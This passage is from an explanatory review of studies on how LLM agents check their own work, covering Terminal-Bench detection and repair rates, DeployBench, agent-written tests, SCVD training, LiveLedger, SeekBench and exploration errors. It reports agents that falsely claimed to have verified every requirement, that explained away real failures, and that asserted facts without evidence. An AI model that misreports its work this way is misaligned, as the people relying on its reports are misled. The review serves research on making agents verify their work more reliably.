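| Candidates that passed the check and were correct, as a share of all that passed | 51.5% | 64.2% | 29.8% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.3% | 78.7% | 26.6% |

GPT-5.5 repaired detected errors three times as often as Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, but detected a smaller share of its own errors. The other models follow the same pattern. The four with the highest final scores detected 49–58% of their wrong candidates, while the six Qwen models detected 63–72%.

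A likely reason is that weaker models make more mistakes that are easy to expose, such as a program that crashes as soon as it runs. A stronger model avoids many of these, so the mistakes left in its first candidate are harder to find. Luo and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so this is a guess. Either way, a higher detection rate does not show that one agent is better at checking than another unless both are tested on the same mistakes.

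Across the ten models, repair rates and final scores have a correlation of 0.98. Repairs are part of the final score, and a more capable model is likely to be better at everything the benchmark tests, so the correlation doesn't mean that training a model to repair errors would raise its score by a similar amount.

In *DeployBench*, a benchmark described below, agents in successful runs responded to a failed command by reading the logs or changing the command 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. Agents in failed runs more often waited or repeated the command, which may help explain why repairs fail. However, *DeployBench* classified these responses with simple text rules, and some of the apparent repetition came from slow commands.

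### What a passed check says about the work

An agent that is about to stop has usually just seen a check pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability that its work is correct at that point. Let *a* be the share of first candidates that are correct, *c* the share of correct candidates that pass, and *d* the detection rate. Fewer than 1% of checks gave no usable result. Ignoring these, a wrong candidate passes with probability 1 − *d*, so

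P(correct | passed) = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)).

With the average values, this is

(0.319 × 0.903) / (0.319 × 0.903 + 0.681 × 0.386) ≈ 0.523.

Out of 100 first candidates, about 32 are correct and 68 are wrong. Around 29 of the correct ones and 26 of the wrong ones pass the agent's check, so a pass raises the probability that the work is correct from 32% to 52%. The measured average is 51.5%, and the small difference comes mostly from averaging across models.

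A passed check multiplies the odds that the work is correct by *c*/(1 − *d*). This factor is only 1.8 for GPT-5.5, compared with 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5's passed work is still correct more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B's, because its first candidates are much better. A user who trusts a strong agent's "all checks passed" is relying mostly on the agent's ability to do the task rather than on the check.

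A second check helps only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If it had the average error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, passing both would raise the probability from 52% to about 72%. Rerunning the same check would leave the probability at 52%, unless its results vary between runs.

A failed check is much stronger evidence. On average, 92.7% of candidates with an apparent error were wrong, so an agent that explains away a failed check is usually making a mistake.

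### How much checking adds

The same measures give an estimate of how much checking improves the score. A wrong candidate becomes a correct solution if the check exposes the error and the agent repairs it. If *r* is the share of detected errors that the agent repairs, then

gain ≈ (1 − *a*)*dr* − *b*,

where *b* is the share of all candidates that were correct until the agent broke them. This resembles Zhang's formula for revised answers, but separates finding an error from fixing it. With the average values, the first part is

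0.681 × 0.614 × 0.494 ≈ 0.206,

or about 21 percentage points. The averages do not include *b*, but false alarms affected only about 3% of all candidates. Even if the agents had broken every one of those, the estimate would still be about 17.5 points.

The measured gain is larger, at 25.4 points. The average score rose from 31.9% for first candidates to 57.3% for final solutions. Averaging across models before multiplying makes the difference look smaller than it is. Calculating the product for each model and then averaging gives only 18.5 points, because the models with the most detected errors repaired the smallest share of them.

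The main explanation is that detection counts only errors found in the first round of checks. An agent can find an error later, or correct it by chance while improving something else. For GPT-5.5, the product is 19.0 points and the measured gain is 29.4. Its first checks missed about 26 wrong candidates in every 100, so it must have corrected at least 10 of those afterwards. The comparison is less exact for some other models, because the first-candidate scores leave out runs that the researchers could not replay, while the final scores cover all runs.

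A prompt that only tells agents to "verify your work" probably can't improve scores much by making them check more often, because they already checked 99.5% of their candidates. Raising this to 100% would add about 0.1 points to the average score if the extra checks worked as well as the others. Raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points would add about 3.4 points, and raising the repair rate by the same amount would add about 4.2. A useful message therefore has to change what the agent tests or how it responds to a failure.

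Agarwal and Jain found that only specific messages helped, which fits this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found small average gains from a verification instruction. These gains seem to count against the conclusion, but the instruction may have led the agents to check more thoroughly.

### What counted as a check

The 99.5% figure depends on a generous definition of a check, which includes displaying a file or listing a folder to confirm that the file exists. LangChain most often saw agents fail by re-reading their code and then stopping, but an agent that did this with a display command would count as having checked its work. If a folder listing shows the expected file name, the candidate also counts as having passed. The 51.5% figure therefore mixes passes from thorough tests with passes from folder listings, and a thorough test may be much better evidence than the average suggests.

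The definition also includes a program's first run. In the Coq example, the task required a compiled file, so the agent would have had to compile its proof even if it weren't checking for errors. Much of what the study measures is ordinary debugging after a first draft, rather than a deliberate review before stopping.

Luo and colleagues count a run as checked if the agent examines the finished candidate at least once before the end, however many edits it makes without testing. This helps reconcile the result with Zhang and colleagues' finding that coding models ran a checking command after only 6–14% of edits.

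The definition of "detection" is also broad. The judges were told to record an error whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent did not notice at first. An agent that printed a wrong value and overlooked it would count as having detected the error and failed to repair it. Agents may therefore have noticed fewer than 61% of errors in the first round, and some of the failed repairs may be errors they never noticed.

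The harness may also have prompted some checks. Harbor's official description, *Terminus-2*, presents a minimal harness in which the model types into a terminal and never asks a user for input. Luo and colleagues add that its standing instructions do not tell the model to verify a solution, and they conclude that the habit of verifying comes largely from the models. But they do not discuss Terminus-2's confirmation step. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) explains that the agent must declare the task complete in two consecutive turns before the run ends, which is meant to reduce early stopping.

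The judges did not count the confirmation as a check, but they would have counted a test that it prompted the agent to run. The confirmation probably had little effect on the 99.5% figure, since agents often test their work before declaring it complete, as in the Coq run. It may have mattered more for errors found late, because it gave agents one more chance to look. All ten agents used the same harness, so the data cannot show how much the confirmation helped.

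### Why an agent's own tests miss errors

Weak checks such as file listings are only part of the problem. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and an empty virtual machine, and asked them to set up the machine to run an experiment from the paper. A hidden program then ran a short version of the experiment. The researchers had completed all 51 tasks themselves.

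Five models passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks. Of the 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop. In 86 of these, the agent had run a meaningful check, such as a script or training command from the project. The other 16 relied only on a shallow check, such as importing the software or displaying its help text.

The meaningful checks missed the problem because they tested something different from the task or easier than it. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift". In one task, the paper described AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to new data. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model, reported success and stopped. The paper's experiment also needed a package for loading real language models. The agent had never installed it, and the toy test could not reveal this because it did not use the package. The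 instructions may have encouraged weak checks, since they required only a simple test.

In 60 of the 102 runs, the agent reported success, but in 32 it reported that the setup was only partly complete. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini made the easy repairs to an old storage system whose code no longer compiled, then reported partial success and stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex completed the same task by writing a 52-line file that connected the old code to a modern library.

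An agent that wrongly reports success needs a better check. An agent that reports that its work is incomplete may just need to be told to continue, or it may lack the ability to finish. GPT-5.4-Mini, which often stopped with a partial report, passed only four of the 51 tasks.

A general reminder can also lead an agent to rerun the same faulty test. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder version of the benchmark. In one of the study's harnesses, Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks. It wrote a final report for 35 of these and stated in each that it had verified all the requirements.

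One task was to design the chip of a small game console so that its simulated picture matched a reference exactly. The agent did not have the reference, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the two pictures. Real repairs removed most of the differences. The agent then compared frame 40 from the chip with frame 60 from its own model, found no difference, and took this as proof that the design was correct.

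When the agent tried to stop, the harness prompted it to re-check every requirement. The agent spent seven more turns using the same software model and again reported an exact match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same language model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

The harness sent this reminder in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues read. They read only a few pairs, so the reminder may have helped elsewhere. In three of the 35 confident reports, the agent had seen a discrepancy and blamed something other than its solution, such as a defect in its own test. Each time, the grader failed the solution on the point the agent had dismissed.

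### Do agents benefit from writing tests?

Telling an agent to write more tests may not help if those tests reflect its own misunderstandings. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using models from late 2025 on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. With the ordinary prompt, which briefly recommends testing unusual cases, GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for only 2.4% of problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests because the models differ in many other ways.

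The more useful comparison changes the instructions given to the same model:

| Model | Added instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

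GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on nearly all problems. It solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. None of the four differences is statistically significant, but this does not show that tests are useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so removing the tests could have done real harm. An agent without a new test file could also run the project's existing tests or try its code directly. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing test files, not of testing in general. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some software versions differed between the two.

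The content of the test files helps explain the weak effect. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print statements than assertions, which check a value against a stated condition and report a failure if it isn't met. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and 5 assertions. A printed value exposes an error only if the agent notices that it is wrong. More than half of the assertions required an exact expected value, which an agent can get wrong if it has misread the task.

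*REAgent* (2026) measures how often such tests are correct. A correct test must reproduce the original bug and pass once the project's real fix is applied, and tests for existing behaviour must pass before and after the fix. Only 13% of the tests a model wrote directly from the problem met this standard. A more structured method that works from written requirements raised the average to between 23% and 46%, depending on the setting. *REAgent* also reports that imperfect tests can still improve an agent's results, perhaps because even a faulty test makes the agent run its code.

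The source of the expected result therefore matters as much as the command in a self-audit checklist. In the export job, an agent could write a test that expects orders from the start date to be missing, and its faulty filter would pass. A better item would state the expected result in advance, such as the order numbers the export should contain. The person who sets the task can often supply these more reliably than the agent.

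### SCVD: training on a stronger model's checks

Luo and colleagues also tried to train agents to check their work better. A common approach is to have a strong model, the teacher, complete many tasks and then train a weaker model, the student, to imitate the full runs. The student learns how the teacher checks and repairs its work, but when the student works alone, it has to deal with its own mistakes, which may be quite different.

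Their method, SCVD (Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation), changes who produces the first candidate:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, which may be right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the same history in its input. It checks the candidate, repairs any error and checks again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final solution passes the official grader.
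4. The student trains on the teacher's part of the run. Its own part remains in the input as context, but it does not learn to imitate it.

Unlike SCoRe, which trains a model on its own revisions through reinforcement learning, SCVD gives the student examples of successful checking to copy.

GLM-5.2 was the teacher for three Qwen students. For each student, SCVD and full imitation used the same tasks, about 7,500 in all. The table gives the average share of tasks solved over three runs. The students had trained on terminal tasks, so SWE-bench tests whether the training carries over to a different kind of work and a different harness.

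| Student | Training | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| | Full imitation | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| | SCVD | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| | Full imitation | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| | SCVD | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| | Full imitation | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| | SCVD | 49.8% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised the Terminal-Bench score by 10 to 17 points and beat full imitation for every student. It also avoided most of the damage that full imitation did on SWE-bench. These gains are much larger than those from prompting agents to verify their work, but SCVD requires thousands of training runs and a stronger teacher.

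On average, the students' first candidates became 5.5 points more accurate, and the gain after the first candidate grew by 7.2 points. The improvement therefore did not come only from checking, and training on the teacher's checks seems to have changed how the students worked from the start. Luo and colleagues do not report separate detection and repair rates for the trained students, so it is unclear which of the two improved.

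Part of the benefit may come from a detailed checklist that the teacher received when it took over. The teacher had to identify the task's concrete requirements and look for evidence of each one, counting only evidence gathered from the real final product after the last relevant change. It also had to avoid tests that took their expected results from the program under test, and to decide whether a failure came from the solution or from the test. The researchers deleted the checklist before training, so the students learned to act as if they had received it.

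Another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B varied only the model that produced the candidates. The student scored 33.3% after training on checks of its own candidates and 29.2% after training on checks of the teacher's. This supports the idea behind SCVD, although the scores varied by one to two points between runs. Luo and colleagues did not test whether giving the checklist directly to an untrained student would produce some of the same gain.

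On tasks that all three versions of a student could solve, SCVD reduced the number of turns by 12–36% compared with the untrained model. The trained students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text, but total token use still fell, in some cases slightly and in others substantially, because fewer turns meant processing the whole history fewer times.

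## Tracking each requirement during a search: LiveLedger

Luo and colleagues gave their teacher model a checklist that called for evidence on each requirement, but only once the student had a complete solution. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested tracking requirements from the first search. Their agents search the web to answer questions, and after each step a model updates a table showing which requirements the evidence supports. Accuracy rose by 11.6 percentage points for one agent and by 5.1 and 2.2 points for the other two.

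### An answer that meets three of four conditions

Each question's answer must satisfy several conditions, or constraints. For example, one question is which rabbi had served both Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut, by August 3, 2024. It has four constraints: the person is a rabbi, worked for the Philadelphia congregation, worked for the West Hartford congregation, and had held both positions by that date.

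One agent found that Stephen Fuchs led the West Hartford congregation from 1997 to 2011. It then ran several nearly identical searches pairing Fuchs's name with the Philadelphia congregation, and gave Fuchs as its answer. The correct answer is Abraham Feldman, who worked in Philadelphia from 1920 to 1925 and then in West Hartford until 1968. By the study's scoring, Fuchs met the first three constraints and failed the fourth.

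Ko and colleagues use the term "illusory completion" for when an agent stops and treats the question as solved, although the evidence contradicts or fails to support at least one constraint. They call the resulting answer "underverified". A correct answer can also be underverified if the agent guessed part of it.

### The Epistemic Ledger

To find such answers, the researchers built the Epistemic Ledger. An evaluator model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, goes through the log of a finished run step by step. For every candidate answer and every constraint, it keeps two entries:

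- **Evidence:** satisfied, refuted or unknown, judged only from the search results.
- **Belief:** affirmed, denied or not addressed, judged only from the agent's written reasoning.

An answer is underverified if the evidence entry for at least one constraint is refuted or unknown. Comparing the two entries reveals four kinds of failure, and one run can contain several of them.

| Failure | Evidence | Agent |
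|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Unknown | Asserts that the answer meets the constraint |
| Overlooked refutation | Refuted | Does not recognise the contradiction |
| Stagnation | Unknown for at least one constraint | Makes no progress in its last three steps, then stops |
| Premature exit | Unknown for at least one constraint | Stops without ever addressing that constraint |

A bare assertion resembles an overclaim on OverclaimBench, since nothing in the agent's input supports it. Stagnation is different because an agent that keeps searching a useless source needs to change its approach, and simply telling it to continue could prolong the stagnation.

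The evaluator also makes mistakes, as the rabbi question shows. It marked the Philadelphia constraint as satisfied because of a search snippet about a wedding Fuchs officiated. It marked the date as refuted because Fuchs took a post in Florida in the summer of 2024, which has no bearing on earlier jobs. The verdict was right, but Fuchs seems to fail the Philadelphia constraint rather than the date. In a test on 30 runs, the majority verdict of three human annotators always matched the evaluator's. However, all 30 runs had fewer than six rounds of tool calls, and most runs in the main experiment were much longer.

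The main experiment used 215 questions from five benchmarks, including 99 from BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches. Each question had at least three constraints that an agent could check independently. Without a tracker, the share of questions with underverified answers ranged from 52.1% for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for long searches, to 94.9% for ASearcher, a smaller model. Tongyi answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but about a third of its correct answers were underverified. All these agents use open models from 2025, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

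### How LiveLedger works

LiveLedger keeps a similar table while the agent is still working. It records the evidence but not the agent's beliefs.

1. A model splits the question into constraints.
2. The agent reasons about what to do next, then searches or opens a page.
3. A model reads the question, the constraints, the current ledger and this latest step. It adds any new candidates, and marks a constraint as true or false only if it can quote direct evidence from the results. All other entries stay unknown.
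4. The harness adds the updated ledger to the agent's input.
5. The agent decides what to do next. Its instructions tell it to keep searching if an entry is unknown, reject a candidate if an entry is false, and answer only when every entry for a candidate is true.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the agent answers or reaches 100 turns.

In two of the three agents, the same model searched and updated the ledger. These agents used ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool use, with gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b. The third agent, Tongyi, could not update the ledger reliably because its training had made its behavior too rigid. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b update the ledger instead and attached it to the search results, a form of input Tongyi could already handle.

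With ReAct, the model uses the tracker to check its own work, although it makes each update without seeing its full history. Tongyi instead gets outside help from a second model. In both cases the evidence comes from the web, and the agent still decides when to stop. The rule about answering is only an instruction. A stricter harness could use a program to reject any answer that lacks proof of completion.

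Other designs rely more on outside checks. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), an independent critic must approve each finding before it enters the ledger. In *FALCA* (2026), the agent submits its constraints and candidates at intervals, and separate agents try to refute the candidates.

### One large gain and two small ones

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
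| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 48.1 |
| with LiveLedger | 58.9% | 51.4% | 16.9 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 41.4 |
| with LiveLedger | 41.4% | 57.7% | 37.1 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 43.8 |
| with LiveLedger | 50.7% | 49.8% | 41.6 |

The study's two headline figures, an 11.6-point gain in accuracy and a 26.5-point fall in underverified answers, both come from gpt-oss-120b. The median improvement across the three agents is 5.1 points on each measure. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy gain amounts to 25 more correct answers on 215 questions, and its 95% interval would be about 2 to 21 points if the two sets of runs were independent. The other two agents gained 11 and about 5 correct answers, which could be due to chance.

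The drop in underverified answers may also be somewhat inflated for gpt-oss-120b. The same model updated the ledger during the run and judged the evidence afterwards, under similar instructions, so it might accept the same misleading snippet both times. The accuracy figures don't have this problem because GPT-5 compared the answers with reference answers.

The tracker changed the kind of failure as well as the number. When the gpt-oss-20b runs are compared question by question, 34 of 96 premature exits became runs with no failure, but 29 became stagnation. Of the 77 runs that had no failure without the tracker, 35 had one with it. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, but bare assertions also became more common for both agents whose ledger gpt-oss-20b maintained. Ko and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can check constraints accurately.

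Tongyi needed only about a third as many turns with the tracker, the clearest reduction in the study. The ReAct agents took slightly fewer turns but made more model calls. A turn consists of the agent's reasoning, an action and its result, so the turn count excludes the call that updates the ledger. With up to one update per turn included, gpt-oss-120b made around 83 calls with LiveLedger and 44 without. Each update takes less compute than a late step of the search, because the model reads only the latest step rather than the whole history.

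The researchers also report that the tracker led all three agents to explore more widely, but they measured this by the number of different candidates per turn. Multiplying that number by the average number of turns gives a rough total. With the tracker, this total rose from about 8 to 14 candidates for gpt-oss-20b and from about 11 to 12 for gpt-oss-120b, but fell from about 13 to 7 for Tongyi. Tongyi therefore seems to have wasted fewer turns rather than explored more.

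### The list or the extra computation?

Since the updates use extra computation, Ko and colleagues compared LiveLedger with an exit check. When the gpt-oss-120b agent tried to answer, the harness added this text to the agent's reasoning: "Wait. Let me check whether we've verified all constraints the answer should satisfy." The agent could then search again, and the harness repeated the check up to three times. These runs averaged 70.5 turns.

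| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | Correct, verified | Correct, underverified | Wrong, verified | Wrong, underverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 22% | 7% | 54% |
| Exit check | 32% | 10% | 14% | 43% |
| LiveLedger | 32% | 19% | 18% | 31% |

The exit check reduced underverified answers by 23.4 points, nearly as much as LiveLedger's 26.5, but it raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. It seems mostly to have made the agent find the missing evidence for answers that were already right. This helps a user who needs to rely on the answer.

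LiveLedger produced more correct answers than the exit check, but its whole lead of 9.4 points came from answers that the evaluator considered underverified. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the tracker steers agents towards fully verified correct answers.

However, the comparison is less clear because the reference list may be incomplete. The researchers reviewed the 37 LiveLedger answers that the evaluator had marked as verified but wrong, with ChatGPT 5.2 doing much of the checking. They concluded that 24 were acceptable answers missing from the list. Counting these as correct would raise LiveLedger's accuracy by about 11 points. The exit check's verified but wrong answers may also include acceptable answers missing from the list.

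The experiment shows that more turns alone do not explain the gain in accuracy, since the exit check used far more turns and achieved much less. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the list, because LiveLedger also adds a separate reading of each search result, a demand for quotations, and explicit rules for rejecting a candidate. A useful comparison would give the agent the constraints and rules at the start, without later updates. *Slipstream* (2026), a study of context compaction, uses a prompt of this kind, which tells the agent to turn the question's constraints into a checklist and to mark every item as verified or rule it out with documented evidence.

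*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the list. GPT-5-mini attempted each question four times. It then split the question into sub-questions, looked for evidence on each one for every candidate answer, and chose the answer with the most support. Accuracy averaged 67.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 64.7% when the model gave each of the same candidates a single overall score, and 59.2% with one attempt and no selection. The explicit list added 2.7 points, about half as much as the extra attempts and overall scoring combined. For Gemini 3 Flash, it added 1.7 points.

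The list barely helped unless missing evidence counted against a candidate. When Zhao and colleagues scored "not found" the same as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, just above the 49.5% of a single attempt. An agent makes the same mistake when it marks a requirement as met because it has seen no evidence to the contrary.

*FineVerify* checks after the search, so a record does not have to be kept during the work to be useful. But its model has up to four candidates to choose from, while an agent facing an exit question usually has one answer it has already decided to give, and the easiest response is to look for more support for it. A live record can show that a candidate has failed while the agent still has most of its turns left to find another. This would explain why the exit check improved the evidence more than the answers. It also fits the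 coding experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a rejection worked slightly better when it came early enough to leave time for repairs.

In the published LiveLedger run on the rabbi question, the agent searched for both congregations together, found Feldman, received a ledger with all four constraints satisfied, opened a biography to confirm the match, and answered. The first ledger update in the log comes after the search that found Feldman, so the log does not show that the tracker prompted that search.

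An agent may also learn more from a record that links each constraint to a particular candidate than from a list of topics it has searched for. In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced how evidence reached the final answer in 1,350 runs by five search agents. They tested how well the share of constraints covered separated correct from incorrect runs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with independent constraints, the score was 0.57 when they counted constraints that appeared in any search, and 0.68 when they counted only those that appeared in searches that supplied evidence for the answer. On BrowseComp questions, where one clue leads to the next, the two scores were 0.46 and 0.76.

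In one of these runs, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars. It kept collecting material about Mars even after retrieving facts that contradicted the question. Its searches covered the constraints, but it never used the results to reject him.

### SeekBench: answering before the evidence is sufficient

Ko and colleagues' evaluator checks each constraint separately. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, which measures more broadly whether an agent had good evidence when it answered. SeekBench gives the results of each search one point if they are clear and one if they are sufficient, and counts two points as good evidence.

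The researchers applied this to 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions, using GPT-4.1-mini to assign the labels. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with four search agents trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents were correct 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they had no supporting evidence.

It is less clear how often these agents answered too soon. The paper's appendix gives a figure of 76.5% of runs, which *DoGBench* (2026) repeats. But in the main results, the trained agents answered without ever reaching good evidence in 35.3% of runs, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. Because an answer ends the run, the 76.5% and 35.3% figures should measure nearly the same thing, and it is hard to see how both can be right. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because it has an exact definition and separate results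 for each agent, from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher.

Even by the lower figure, about one run in three ended too soon. The true rate may be higher for questions with several parts, because the labelling model compared the search results with the search query, not with the whole question. An agent that found clear evidence about one congregation could therefore count as having good evidence, even if it had found nothing about the other.

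By this measure, reinforcement learning made early answers less common, but it can still teach an agent to guess when a search fails. *EchoSpec* (2026) explains that when an agent is rewarded only for matching the reference answer, wrong answers and declining to answer both earn nothing, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than declining. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-7B initially declined to answer 47% of questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. After at most 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 method, it declined only 3–14%.

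These results are compatible if training teaches an agent to search more, which helps when the evidence exists, and also to answer regardless of what it finds. The same kind of reward can also cause unnecessary searching. *SAAS* (2026) found that agents kept searching after they had enough evidence because the reward gave no signal about whether another search was useful.

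## Prompting agents to explore: grid maps and online shops

LiveLedger shows an agent which requirements its candidates meet, but the agent still has to decide whether to look for more candidates. Researchers call this a choice between exploration, which means acting to get new information, and exploitation, which means using the information the agent already has. Suppose an agent must buy the lightest laptop under $1,000, and the first page of results includes one that weighs 1.4 kg. Buying it is exploitation, while opening the second page to look for a lighter one is exploration, which takes time and may turn up nothing better.

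An agent can score low because it explored too little or because it made poor use of what it found. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) separate these causes in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*. After each attempt, they calculate how much an ideal player could earn using only what the agent has seen so far. In their example, the highest possible score is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most it could with what it knows, so it misses the other 6 points only because of what it has not discovered. It then tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, but an ideal player with its new knowledge could earn 12. The agent's score has dropped, but the loss due to missing knowledge has halved from 6 points to 3.

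### Counting errors on a partly hidden map

This method requires an ideal player for every environment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, instead judge each move without assuming a particular strategy. Their agent moves through a grid one cell at a time. It sees only its position, the directions open to it, and any task in its current cell. Tasks have random code names. A task may depend on other tasks, so the agent often finds one before it can complete it and has to return later. The run ends when the agent completes a goal task or has made three times as many moves as there are accessible cells.

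The first step in computing the measure is to identify which cells are worth heading for. A task is "ready" if the agent has found it and completed everything it depends on.

| Situation | Cells worth heading for | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells next to visited ones | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | The cells of the ready tasks | Exploitation error |
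| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Both errors |

A move that brings the agent closer to none of these cells is an error. This rule alone would excuse an agent that paces between two targets, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a score for the moves since the agent last completed a task or entered a new cell:

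*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*.

Here *c* is the number of closed loops in the path. The term *e* adds one each time the agent repeats a step between the same two cells, in either direction, more than twice, and *n* adds one for every visit to a cell after the second. If there are several targets, a move that raises *S* is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

One of their example paths goes back and forth along a corridor. Suppose the agent has just completed a task in the middle cell and has already visited the cells to its left and right. No other task is ready, and an unvisited cell lies beyond each end of the visited stretch.

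| Move | Agent's cell | *S* | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle | 0 | |
| 1 | Right | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | No |
| 3 | Left | 0 | No |
| 4 | Middle | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Right | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Middle | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Left | 5 | Yes |

The agent can reverse course once without penalty. Every move from its third visit to the middle cell onward is an exploration error, so its exploration error rate is 4/7, or 0.57.

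Across 13 models, the logarithm of this rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. The link is strong partly because the task requires an agent to find a goal before completing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run but explored differently. In the second half of a run, Opus tended to head straight for known targets, while Gemini kept visiting new cells.

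### An instruction to explore and a record of the map

Park and colleagues tested two ways of helping agents on these maps. One was a short addition to the opening prompt that told the agent to prioritize exploration and move deliberately towards cells it had not visited. Other versions of the prompt told it to prioritize exploitation, told it to balance the two, or gave no advice. The exploration prompt produced the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate of the four, but they show results only for GPT-4.1, in a chart without exact values. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from a single model from 2025 with 27 runs per prompt. The exploration instruction was also unusually specific, since it named the kind of cell to look for.

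The other aid was a record in the harness. After every move, a simple program listed the visited cells, the reachable cells not yet visited, the obstacles, the tasks found so far and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have worked all of this out from earlier observations. The prompt did not tell it to explore, so these results show the effect of the record alone:

| Model | Successful runs | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves per successful run |
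|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| with the record | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| with the record | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

The gains are 8 and 10 more successes in 27 runs. The agents found more with fewer moves, which suggests they had been wasting much of their search on cells they had already seen. The record probably helped because, unlike the case file in the patient-advocacy tests, it listed what remained.

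Such a record suits a grid unusually well, because a program can list every unvisited neighbouring cell. Real tasks also contain clues that the random code names remove. When Park and colleagues gave the tasks meaningful names from a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 45% of runs instead of 15%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors.

### Stopping on page 1 of 88

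An online shop gives an agent a reason to stop that the grid does not, because the first page usually contains something acceptable. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces where an agent searches, compares products and places an order. Each request has exactly one best product, which meets every requirement and beats the other qualifying products on every stated preference. They ran each task in two shops with the same products and product information. One was neutral, and the other promoted products other than the best one through sponsored slots, rankings, discount labels and similar devices.

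In the five hardest tasks, the shop lists 2,112 products on 88 pages, and the best one is never on the first page in the default order. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its high reasoning setting, bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral shop. In all 50 runs in the promotional shop, it stopped on page 1 and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best.

Li and colleagues call this "premature search closure". No run reached the limit of 250 steps, so the agent always chose to stop. In the neutral shop, it was able to find the best product, either by going past the first page or by sorting and filtering. More reasoning did not solve the problem in shops of this size, but in smaller shops with about 70 products, raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased the same model's success from 51.7% to 90.0%, despite the promotions.

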